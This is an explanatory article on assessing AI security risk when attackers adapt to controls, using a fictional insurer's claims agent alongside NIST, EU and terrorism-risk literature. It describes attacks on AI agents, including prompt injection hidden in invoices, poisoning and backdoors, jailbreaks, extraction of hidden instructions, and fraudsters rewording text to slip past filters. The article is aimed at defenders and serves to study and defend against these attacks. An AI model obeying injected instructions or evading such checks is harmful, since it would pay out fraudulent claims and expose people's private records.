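# AI risk assessment when attackers adapt to controls

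## Risk assessment, AI systems and attackers who adapt

In an AI risk assessment, an organisation that builds or uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system works out what harm could come of it, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether to accept the risk. Banks, insurers, hospitals and government departments do some version of this, usually before they approve a system and again at intervals while it runs. Some harm is accidental, such as when a model misreads a date or a server fails. Other harm comes from people who want something out of the system. They study its safeguards, and when one attempt fails, they try a different approach or a different company.

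In a conventional risk assessment, assessors rate each risk's likelihood and severity without modeling how an attacker would respond to the safeguards. In an adversary-aware assessment, they also write down who would attack, what those people want and how they would respond to each safeguard. This hardly matters for the misread date, but a fraud rating can be meaningless without it.

### The claims agent

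The running example is a fictional insurer that uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as produce text. The claims agent reads the emails and attachments that claimants send, looks up their policies, and pays claims of up to £2,000 without human review. This design is plausible, but it poses a security risk because strangers write most of what the agent reads, and the agent can open private records and move money.

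### Basic terms

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define risk as a measure of how far a possible event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. For the claims agent, one such event is a payment on a false claim.

A threat is anything that could bring the event about. Security specialists often distinguish the threat source (here, a fraudster) from the threat event (the arrival of the fraudster's email). A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can exploit, and the claims agent has one built in. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives its instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a repair invoice can act as an instruction.

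A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe. The £2,000 ceiling is meant to limit severity. A filter that scans attachments for suspicious text would be meant to reduce likelihood, as would a rule that staff telephone some claimants before paying them. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and a manager who signs off the system accepts that risk.

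An adaptive attacker is a person or group who learns about the controls and changes method or target in response. The learning can be very simple. A fraudster might send the insurer a large claim, wait while a human examines it, and then send a small one that the agent pays at once. The fraudster now knows roughly where the agent's payment ceiling lies, and can keep every later claim below it and send more of them under other names. The ceiling still limits the loss on each payment but not the number of payments, so an assessor who credited it with limiting the total loss would underestimate the residual risk.

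Security researchers use "adaptive" in a narrower sense. Vassilev and colleagues treat an attack as adaptive when the analyst explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the defences. That standard is useful for testing a single defence, but an organisation also has to consider attackers it leaves out, such as the fraudster who gives up on the claims agent and rings the insurer's call centre instead.

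### Who assesses, when, and what they decide

The standard procedure for assessing risk comes from information security. In 2011 NIST divided the management of information security risk into four parts: framing, assessing, responding to and monitoring risk. Framing means deciding what the organisation wants to protect and how much risk it will tolerate. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* lists four elements to assess: threats, vulnerabilities, the impact on the organisation's work, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. When the threat is a person, that likelihood is the hardest of the four to determine in advance, because it depends partly on what the person decides after encountering the controls.

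Practice varies widely between organisations. In one possible arrangement at the insurer, the head of claims wants the agent and owns its risks. Security and data protection specialists examine the design with help from the model's supplier, and a risk team that did not build the system challenges their findings. A committee or a senior executive then approves the agent, refuses it, or approves it on conditions such as a lower ceiling or human review of every new customer's first claim.

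NIST describes assessment as a three-step process in which the organisation prepares, conducts the assessment and then keeps the results up to date. An insurer would normally reassess the agent on a fixed date, and sooner if it gave the agent new powers or changed the underlying model. The people who made the original decision can then leave the agent as it is, restrict it or switch it off.

Each risk goes into a risk register, the organisation's list of risks, with a rating, an owner and controls. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft, recommends that organisations feed their technology risk registers into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, with oversight and resources from senior leadership. This lets directors weigh the claims agent against the enterprise's other risks, but it can also carry weak assumptions from the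 registers into the profile. The board may see "claims fraud: medium" without seeing the guess about fraudsters' behaviour that the rating depends on.

Each organisation decides how much residual risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level of risk tolerance because it depends too heavily on the context and use. An insurer might accept a few small false payments but refuse any real chance of leaking medical records.

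### Three situations that share a name

People use the phrase "AI security risk" for at least three situations.

| Situation | Example | Place in an assessment of the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on the organisation's AI system | A fraudster hides instructions to the agent in an attached invoice | Central |
| Misuse of the system by its own users | A member of staff has the agent look up a neighbour's policy | Central |
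| Outsiders' use of AI to attack the organisation | A fraudster generates photographs of a flood that never happened | Relevant because it changes attackers' costs |

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people that May, similarly distinguishes cyberattacks that target AI systems from harms caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.) That grouping suits incident responders, but in an adversary-aware assessment misuse belongs with the attacks, because misuse, unlike a malfunction, involves a person who can change tactics.

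Outsiders' use of AI is mostly a problem for the organisation's general security, since it affects much more than any one system. Governments treat it as a separate subject. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs US agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector".

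Assessors of the claims agent need to consider software that can make forgery cheaper. A fraudster who cares only about money will attempt a fraud when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of trying. If software cuts the cost of a convincing forgery to a tenth, the chance of success needed to make sending it worthwhile also falls to a tenth. A control that once deterred fraudsters because getting round it took an afternoon's work may then deter nobody, even though the control has not changed.

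The situations can overlap in a single email. A claimant might use a chatbot to write an invoice and then hide an instruction to the insurer's claims agent inside it. The chatbot made the invoice easier to produce, but the harm comes through the insurer's system, so the case belongs in that system's assessment.

### The main attacks on AI systems

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks in much finer detail, but four broad kinds are enough to follow most discussions.

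An attacker can poison a model's training data by inserting or altering examples, which can change what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues describe how developers may train on material from a published list of web addresses, some of which an attacker can buy and fill with new content. An attacker can also poison a model directly and offer it to others, and researchers have found hidden behaviours that survive a customer's later training. The claims agent is exposed to poisoned claims only if the insurer trains it on past claims, so an assessor should ask early whether it does.

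**Misleading inputs.** Evasion attacks alter the inputs to an already trained model so that it gives the wrong answer. In well-known demonstrations, researchers made image classifiers label stop signs as speed limit signs. A fraudster might try the same on the claims agent with a doctored photograph of a dented car.

**Prompt injection** is text placed in what an AI system reads to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. Vassilev and colleagues call it direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the system will read later. The distinction is less clear for the claims agent, because a claimant's email is both the user's request and a document from a stranger. In a related attack, the jailbreak, a user tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce. Jailbreaks account for much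 of the misuse that developers worry about.

**Extraction of data or models.** An attacker queries the system to extract private information, such as its training data, the records it can consult or its developer's hidden instructions. This can be easy. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used a small set of fixed queries to recover more than 60% of the hidden instructions for certain combinations of model and dataset. Other attackers try to copy the model or build one that behaves much like it, often so that they can learn more about their target before another attack. A fraudster with a close enough copy of the claims agent could practise on it without the insurer seeing the failed attempts.

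Defences exist against all of these, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used machine learning algorithms lack the strongest kind of mathematical proof of security. Developers have mostly adopted defences because they appear to work in practice, and new attacks may defeat them. Some common measures against model copying, such as limiting the number of queries or watching for suspicious ones, fail against motivated attackers with enough resources. A control's good record is therefore real evidence, but only about the attackers it has faced so far.

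An attacker does not have to use any of these methods. AI systems run on ordinary computers, which can also be attacked in conventional ways. Vassilev and colleagues leave those attacks to other taxonomies, but the insurer has to include them because they can cause the same loss. For example, a fraudster who finds prompt injection too difficult may steal an administrator's password and raise the payment ceiling.

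### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

Many of the documents that assessors rely on come from US federal agencies, which must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, requires the change. President Trump issued the order on 29 September 2026, and it appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October.

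The new term covers the same technology. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, applies to reports, websites, policy documents and other non-statutory material, and doesn't require anyone to rewrite older regulations or contracts. Statutes still refer to AI, but that could change, because the order gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days to propose legislative language on the subject.

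When NIST (2026) announced a draft successor to its attack taxonomy in November, it called the draft an "SI Report" and described a glossary for "the security of SI systems", where the 2025 edition had "AI systems". This wording is easy to misread because the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, while a federal paper on "SI systems" may only concern a customer service chatbot.

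Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials were mostly complying, but that both terms still appeared on some departments' websites. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". An insurer that works from both federal and state guidance may therefore find two names for its claims agent, and should list the agent only once in the risk register.

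## How conventional AI governance assessments treat attackers

A conventional assessment starts with an inventory of AI systems and ends with a date for the next review. It usually accounts for attackers only through a likelihood rating. The organisation uses that rating to help decide which controls to pay for, who approves the system and how soon to review it again.

### The claims agent in a conventional assessment

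The insurer first records the claims agent in its inventory, listing the agent's purpose, its owner, the model's supplier and the data the agent can access. This step matters because nobody will assess an agent that a claims team sets up on its own and never reports.

Next, the insurer classifies the agent to determine how much scrutiny it gets. The insurer might sort its systems into three tiers by what they can do. A tool that drafts internal memos would go in the lowest tier. The claims agent handles personal data and pays out money, so it goes in the highest tier and gets a full assessment.

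The assessors then list what could go wrong and rate each risk from 1 to 5, once for likelihood and once for severity. They multiply the two ratings and place the result on a five-by-five grid, called a risk matrix. Every organisation defines the ratings for itself. The insurer uses these:

| Rating | Likelihood (chance of an incident in the next year) | Severity (cost of the incident) |
|---|---|---|
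| 1 | Under 5% | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 3 | 20% to 50% | £10,000 to £100,000 |
| 4 | 50% to 80% | £100,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

One risk on the list is prompt injection. A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and the agent pays a claim it should have refused. The assessors think this will probably happen within a year, so they rate the likelihood 4. The ceiling limits each payment to £2,000, but a fraudster who finds a trick that works might use it twenty times before anyone notices. That would cost £40,000, which makes the severity 3 and the risk score 4 × 3 = 12.

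The insurer's rules require another control before the agent goes live if any score is 10 or more. The team adds a filter that scans emails and attachments for text that looks like instructions to the agent. The filter caught nearly all the sample attacks in the supplier's trials, so the assessors cut the likelihood to 1. The severity stays at 3 because an attack that got through would cost as much as before, so the residual rating is 1 × 3 = 3.

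The score determines who signs off on the risk and how often it is reviewed. The insurer lets the head of claims accept any risk that scores below 5, with a review once a year. Risks that score from 5 to 9 go to the chief risk officer, who reviews them every six months. If the assessors had cut the likelihood to 2 instead of 1, the score would have been 6, so a more senior person would have made the decision and reviewed it after six months instead of a year.

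The assessors had little basis for choosing between 1 and 2. Choosing 1 means assuming that fraudsters will keep sending the kind of text the supplier used in its trials, which is a poor assumption if they can reword an invoice. The form has no box for this assumption, so the register records only "filter in place, likelihood 1". A reviewer seeing only this entry a year later may well renew both the rating and the control.

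### General faults of the risk matrix

Some of the matrix's problems are unrelated to attackers. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher.

The insurer's matrix can give very different risks the same score, and can score a smaller risk above a larger one. A risk with a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3 scores 12, whether it is a 50% chance of losing £10,000 (an average loss of £5,000 a year) or an 80% chance of losing £100,000 (£80,000 a year). A small payment error with a 55% chance of costing £12,000 also scores 12, while a leak of medical records with a 15% chance of costing £900,000 scores 8 (2 × 4). Yet the leak's average cost (£135,000 a year) is about twenty times the error's (£6,600). Cox found that a matrix can do worse than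 choosing at random when the likelier risks are also the milder ones, as they are here.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, notes that such matrices are still prevalent and proposes replacing them with simulations of financial loss. Assessors would estimate ranges for how often each kind of incident happens and what it costs, and a computer would draw from those ranges many times to show the spread of possible losses. This avoids the ranking errors above but does not correct the rating for the filter, because Huwyler models a control as a reduction in the frequency or size of losses and takes the frequencies from experts and past data. An assessor who wrongly believes that the filter will stop nearly every attack would make the same mistake in the simulation.

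### What NIST asks for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary, but Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, observes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. The framework groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It includes all the steps that the insurer followed. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) chapter has clauses on keeping an inventory (Govern 1.6), periodic review (Govern 1.5) and showing that the system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" (Measure 2.6).

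Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, is probably the most important clause for assessing attackers. NIST says an organisation can base these estimates on how it expects people to use the system, past uses of comparable systems, published incident reports, the views of outsiders, or "other data". The named sources are good for the misread date but weaker for a fraudster who has not yet met the filter, since past incidents happened under other controls. However, "other data" could include a written account of who would attack the agent, or the findings of a red team, meaning people or software assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

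Under Measure 2.7, a separate clause on security, organisations evaluate and document "AI system security and resilience". The explanatory text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, lists common concerns such as adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data. The clause doesn't set a test method or a pass mark. The insurer could cite it after specialists who knew exactly how the filter worked had spent two weeks attacking the filter, or after simply filing a one-page letter from the supplier.

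Several other clauses give a careful assessor reasons to go further:

- Measure 2.3 calls for performance measured in "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". The claims agent's setting includes people who want to cheat it, so a literal reading supports testing against them.
- Measure 1.2 covers regular checks on whether existing controls work.
- Measure 1.3 brings in independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.
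- Measure 1.1 has organisations document any risk that they cannot measure. For prompt injection, "we do not know" may be a better entry than a 1 that nobody can defend.

NIST also warns that people can oversimplify or game risk measurements, and that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation.

NIST (2024) later published a profile, or supplement, for generative AI, the kind of model behind the claims agent. It covers twelve risks, and the AI Alliance lists information security among them, along with others such as data privacy, bias and confabulation (false statements presented as fact). Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions in the profile. It discusses both direct and indirect prompt injection and suggests red teaming against them, so an insurer that followed it closely would have to consider the fraudster's invoice. However, organisations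 can choose which of the suggested actions to take.

NIST puts most of its detail about attackers in documents other than the AI RMF. Its November 2026 draft taxonomy concentrates on attacks against AI agents, which NIST says it classifies partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST is also drafting a Cyber AI Profile, organised around its general cybersecurity framework. These documents complement the AI RMF, which directs readers to NIST's cybersecurity guidance, according to a US Department of Defense guide. But if an organisation's security department reads the taxonomy and its governance committee reads the AI RMF, the person who fills in the likelihood may never see a description of the attacker.

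When NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents, the most common position was to extend the existing frameworks with material specific to agents rather than replace them, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took that view. They would bear much of the cost of a new regime, so their preference is weak evidence that the existing frameworks are good enough.

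In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, according to NIST's website for the framework. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The illustration in the announcement shows the same four functions. Organisations that use the clauses above, especially Map 5.1 and Measure 2.7, should compare them with the draft before building a new assessment on either version.

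### International standards, EU law and US bank supervision

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Clause 6.1 requires a risk assessment but, as Huwyler notes, lets the organisation choose the method. Dhiman writes that the standard also requires a separate impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect people or society, and that an annex lists 38 controls.

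Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, usually for three years with an audit each year. The certificate covers the organisation's management processes, not the safety of any one system. A customer who sees it on an insurer's website can infer that the insurer has a consistent way of assessing AI risks, but not that anyone has tried to trick its AI claims agent.

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, adapts the risk management guidance in ISO 31000 to AI. According to Huwyler, ISO 31000 requires organisations to use the best available information. That principle favours findings from assessments that account for adversaries, where available. For example, an insurer that has paid specialists to attack its own AI agent should give their findings more weight than a supplier's trial on somebody else's data.

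The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its main requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system (broadly, the company that develops it) to run a risk management system, which Huwyler describes as covering known and foreseeable risks. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate. A fraudster rewording an invoice after a filter blocks it is arguably a foreseeable risk. If so, the Act already requires some thought about how attackers respond, although it doesn't prescribe a method.

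These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. High-risk systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment, education and credit scoring, now have until 2 December 2027. AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, which Annex I lists, has until 2 August 2028. (Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a code of practice.)

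Articles 9 and 15 might not apply to the claims agent at all. Annex III covers the pricing of life and health insurance, but an agent that pays home and motor claims would probably fall outside it, even if the insurer sold policies in the EU. Dhiman describes scholars' criticism that the Act's categories are largely static, because they depend on whether a system's intended purpose appears on a list rather than on the measured probability and severity of harm. A fraudster would target the agent because strangers can write to it and it can send money, whatever its intended purpose.

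In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for examiners who look at banks' use of AI. It suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. Banks may classify an agent by those consequences, by how much authority they have given it and by how closely people oversee it, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

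The OCC doesn't supervise insurers, but its approach would put the claims agent near the top of any list. The approach also helps when attackers adapt, because an assessor can usually work out the most damage an agent could do with its powers, whereas the chance that somebody will make it do so depends on other people's choices. The framework has components on cybersecurity and testing, and one of its six pillars concerns evidence that controls continue to work. However, the OCC presents its considerations as illustrative and leaves much to the examiner's judgement.

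All of these documents allow an organisation to model its attackers, and some of the clauses are hard to satisfy properly without doing so. The documents leave the method open because the same text has to serve a hospital, a bank and a ten-person software company. The drawback is that an organisation can follow most of them by filling in a risk matrix with guesses.

### What threat hunters ask

Threat hunters are security specialists who look for intruders that an organisation's automatic defences have missed. In *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently*, an opinion article for the privacy and AI governance association IAPP, McNamara argues that they approach AI systems with a different assumption from most governance staff. McNamara is a threat hunter for US Army Cyber Command.

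In McNamara's account, traditional governance focuses on whether a system behaves as intended under expected conditions, while threat hunters assume that someone will eventually probe, manipulate or repurpose any system exposed to users or outside data. If a hospital were about to adopt an AI triage tool, for example, a governance committee would discuss privacy notices, the supplier's contract and human oversight. Security staff would ask what happens if an attacker slowly degrades the tool's output, how the hospital would detect it, and which records would reveal misuse.

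Similar questions expose gaps in the insurer's assessment. For example, who would notice if the agent paid twenty false claims of £1,900 each, and from what data? The assessors assumed that somebody would notice after about twenty false claims. If nobody noticed until the two-hundredth, the loss would be £380,000 and the severity would be 4.

Organisations often count human oversight as a control, but McNamara is also sceptical of this, because people who handle too many alerts stop examining them. McNamara cites a 2024 survey in which security operations centres ignored 62% of alerts and analysts' accuracy fell by 40% after extended shifts. Those figures for security analysts may not apply to claims handlers. Still, an insurer that relies on staff to telephone some claimants should find out how many calls each person makes in a day and what they do when a claimant doesn't answer.

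The article draws on professional experience and a few cited findings. It doesn't compare organisations that involve threat hunters with organisations that don't, so it can't show how much difference they make. But McNamara's recommendation is modest. She or he recommends that organisations include operational security staff when choosing a system, planning its deployment and monitoring it, rather than waiting until something has gone wrong. An adversary-aware assessment needs those people, but it also needs to cover what the fraudster will do next if the filter works, which the article doesn't address.

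The table below sets the two kinds of assessment side by side. Real assessments often fall somewhere between them.

| | Conventional assessment | Adversary-aware assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How likely is this harm, and how severe would it be? | Who would attack, what do they want, and what would they do after meeting each control? |
| Source of likelihood | Past incidents, expected use and expert judgement | Attackers' aims, skills and costs, and the results of attempts to defeat the controls |
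| Treatment of controls | A control lowers the rating of the risk it addresses | A control may stop attackers, change their method or send them to another target |
| Evidence | Policies, suppliers' test results and incident records | Attacks by testers who know about the controls, and signs that real attackers have changed their methods |
| Review | On a fixed date, or when the system changes | Also when attackers' methods, costs or targets change |

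### The case for conventional assessment

Many AI failures involve no attacker. Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the public AI Incident Database recorded between May and November 2025. Misuse, which includes prompt injection and faked images, accounted for 61%. Another 27% were unreliable outputs, in which a system produced something false or illogical without outside manipulation. Bias and gradual loss of accuracy hardly appeared, which Huwyler attributes to companies not disclosing such failures. Huwyler notes that MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, largely leaves out these kinds of failure. An insurer that worked only from a list of attacks could miss an AI agent that underpays honest people.

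A related strength of conventional assessments is that they cover fairness and legal duties. The AI RMF has separate clauses on privacy and fairness, and in a conventional assessment the committee that considers fraud considers these too. For example, an honest claimant might write "please ignore my last email and pay the garage directly", which looks a lot like an instruction to the agent. If the insurer tightens the filter to stop fraudsters, it will delay more claims like that one, and perhaps more from people who write in a second language. An assessor who thinks only about attackers has no reason to count those delays as harm.

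Directors also need to compare risks of different kinds, which is the purpose of NIST's draft guidance on technology risk across the enterprise. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the bulletin that announced the draft, says that its approach lets organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms "comparable to non-technical enterprise risks". Executives can then divide money between, say, claims fraud and flood damage to an office. Adversary-aware work often produces a description of several things a fraudster might do, which is harder to compare with flood damage. Without a common measure, a board has to compare the risks by instinct, although Cox's criticism shows that a poor number can mislead it.

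A conventional assessment of a simple system can take an afternoon, while a serious attempt to attack the system takes specialists, time and a safe copy to attack. An insurer with two hundred AI systems can't test them all this way and doesn't need to. It can put every system through the conventional process and reserve attack testing for those that read text from strangers and can also move money or open private records. The claims agent would need attack testing. A tool that suggests meeting times to staff probably would not, unless somebody later gave it access to staff email.

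## Why fixed attack probabilities mislead

When the insurer's assessors cut the likelihood of prompt injection to 1, they treated fraud attempts like floods, which occur at some average rate whatever anyone does. Specialists in terrorism risk have debated this shortcut since the 2000s, when the US government wanted a way to divide its security budget among many possible targets.

### The formula

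The usual calculation multiplies three quantities:

Risk = probability of attack × probability of success given attack × consequence

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) gives the common names for the three factors that are multiplied to get expected loss. Threat is the probability that someone attacks in a particular way, vulnerability is the probability that such an attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does.

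The insurer's ratings fit this formula. Suppose the assessors put the chance of an attempt this year at 80%, the chance that it gets past the filter at 5%, and the resulting loss at £40,000. The chance of a loss is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, which falls in the band for a likelihood rating of 1. The expected loss is £1,600 a year.

Engineers developed this kind of calculation, called probabilistic risk assessment, for hazards that nobody causes on purpose. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces an early use to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. Analysts can use river records to estimate how often high water comes, and engineering models to estimate how often a levee fails under it. Building a higher levee makes failure less likely without changing how often high water comes.

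### How the attacker's decisions change the numbers

Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the formula can produce bad advice when the hazard is a person. Gerald Brown is an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Cox is the critic of risk matrices.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to work. That leaves the third. The attacker's response to the ranking makes it wrong, since the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening.

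A different attacker, unsure what would work, might treat the ranking as advice and carry out the attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. The ranking would then prove accurate only because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts might produce the same list for either attacker, so its accuracy depends on how the attacker uses it.

Brown and Cox also argue that a target's "vulnerability", the probability that an attack succeeds "given attack", depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait, even if the defences stay the same. If the chance of success varies from day to day and the attacker strikes only when it reaches some threshold, a patient attacker with a threshold close to 100% will attack rarely and nearly always succeed, while an impatient one will attack sooner and fail more often. If the insurer's filter went offline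 for an hour each week during updates, the 5% would be the chance of success for a fraudster who sends an invoice at a random moment, and would badly underestimate the chance for one who had noticed the gap and waited for it.

Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things about the target that the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox use an invented example to show how much this can matter.

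### The example of two attacks

An attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, A or B. Both sides agree at the start that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B has a 60% chance. Either would kill 1 million people if it succeeded and the defender had done nothing. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths at either target to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, and the defences don't affect the chance of success, so the attacker has no reason to avoid a defended target.

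Suppose first that the attacker can't learn anything more. B is the better bet, so the attacker always chooses B.

- Defending B alone saves 900,000 lives if the attack succeeds, or 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 on average.
- Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Defending B alone is better, as the standard analysis would recommend.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, but not whether A will. There is a 60% chance that B will work, in which case the attacker uses it and succeeds. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker falls back on A, which still has a 30% chance of succeeding.

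- Defending B alone again saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000. It saves nobody when the attacker turns to A.
- Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000 when the attacker uses B, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 96,000 when the attacker uses A. The total is 576,000.

Splitting is now better, although the initial estimates and the defences have not changed. The defender who protects only B is right about the odds of each attack but wrongly assumes that the attacker will decide based on those odds.

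Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can check both attacks, and who picks A if both would work. The attacker then uses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise gives up. The last row of this table applies the same arithmetic to that case:

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Lives saved by defending B | Lives saved by splitting |
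|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 100% | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each will work | 30% | 42% | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Brown and Cox call this last case the least risky for the defender because it is the only one in which the attacker sometimes doesn't attack. It does have the fewest attacks, but not the fewest deaths. An attacker who checks everything strikes only when sure of success, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can learn nothing.

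A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't name one correct probability for attack B. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence that does best in the worst of the plausible cases, an approach called robust optimisation. But they also describe when the simple answer is safe. If research could move B's chance of success only to 40% or 80%, and A's only to 25% or 35%, B would stay the attacker's better choice whatever the attacker learned, so the defender could simply protect B.

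### Why past attacks can mislead too

An obvious response is to replace the experts' guesses with records of real attacks. Brown and Cox have a second invented example for this, in which some attackers are better trained than others:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
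| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works nearly twice as well as A for both groups of attackers. A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against A and expect attackers who switched to B to fail more often, but the elite attackers will succeed more often if they switch.

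Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it could easily appear in an insurer's fraud records. Organised gangs may favour forged invoices, while amateurs try prompt injection with little skill. Prompt injection would then look harmless in the records until a gang started using it.

### The dispute over the US bioterrorism assessment

The practical argument began a few years before Brown and Cox's paper, with a 2006 Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that follows an attack step by step, with a probability on each branch. Some branches were terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, and experts supplied the probabilities for those as well.

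The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the work in 2008 and recommended that nobody base decisions on it until DHS corrected its faults. These included mathematical errors, needless complexity and, more fundamentally, the treatment of terrorists' decisions as random events. The reviewers wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In other words, analysts should work out what the attacker would do from the attacker's aims and knowledge of the defences, instead of asking an expert for a percentage.

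DHS (2008) disputed most of this in a reply to the draft. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered how terrorists make decisions. It also objected that the reviewers' alternative models assumed an attacker who always knows which choices will do the most damage, when even the US government can't always predict that. A simpler analysis that DHS had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement is mildly reassuring about the arithmetic, but both analyses could still be wrong about how terrorists behave.

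Ezell and colleagues made the fuller case for probabilities. One of them, Steven Bennett, had managed the DHS assessment, and Brown had served on the committee that criticised it.

People who favor numerical estimates argue partly that the alternative is often a vague phrase. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, meant odds of 65%, but State Department staff took the phrase to mean something much less likely. The other analysts had all agreed to the wording without noticing that they disagreed about the risk. When Kent asked them what odds they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

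Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They propose that analysts estimate probabilities for the current defences and re-estimate them whenever the defences change. Because nobody can be sure whether the attackers have noticed a change, they suggest showing decision makers both the old and new estimates. They hold that every probability, whether of a terrorist attack or an engineering failure, depends on what the analyst currently knows.

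Brown and Cox (2011) reject that last step in a later exchange, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. They argue that analysts can't account for knowledge that only the attacker has, however often they revise their estimates. They also respond to the complaint that they used toy examples, pointing out that one counterexample disproves a general claim. That is logically correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice or by how much.

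The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox use probabilities throughout their own example, and the National Research Council said that probability theory was suited to the task. Re-estimating after each new defence, as Ezell and colleagues propose, would account for any attacker response that an expert could foresee. But it can't show the defender whether the first or second row of the table describes the attacker. Somebody has to ask what the attacker could learn, and an expert who is asked only for a percentage may never consider that.

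In its 2010 review, the National Research Council judged the Department of Homeland Security's models for natural hazards to be near the state of the art. But it found multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence inadequate for terrorism, because a choice that affects one factor can alter the others. It still thought the three factors were a sensible way to organise the problem.

### Airport metal detectors

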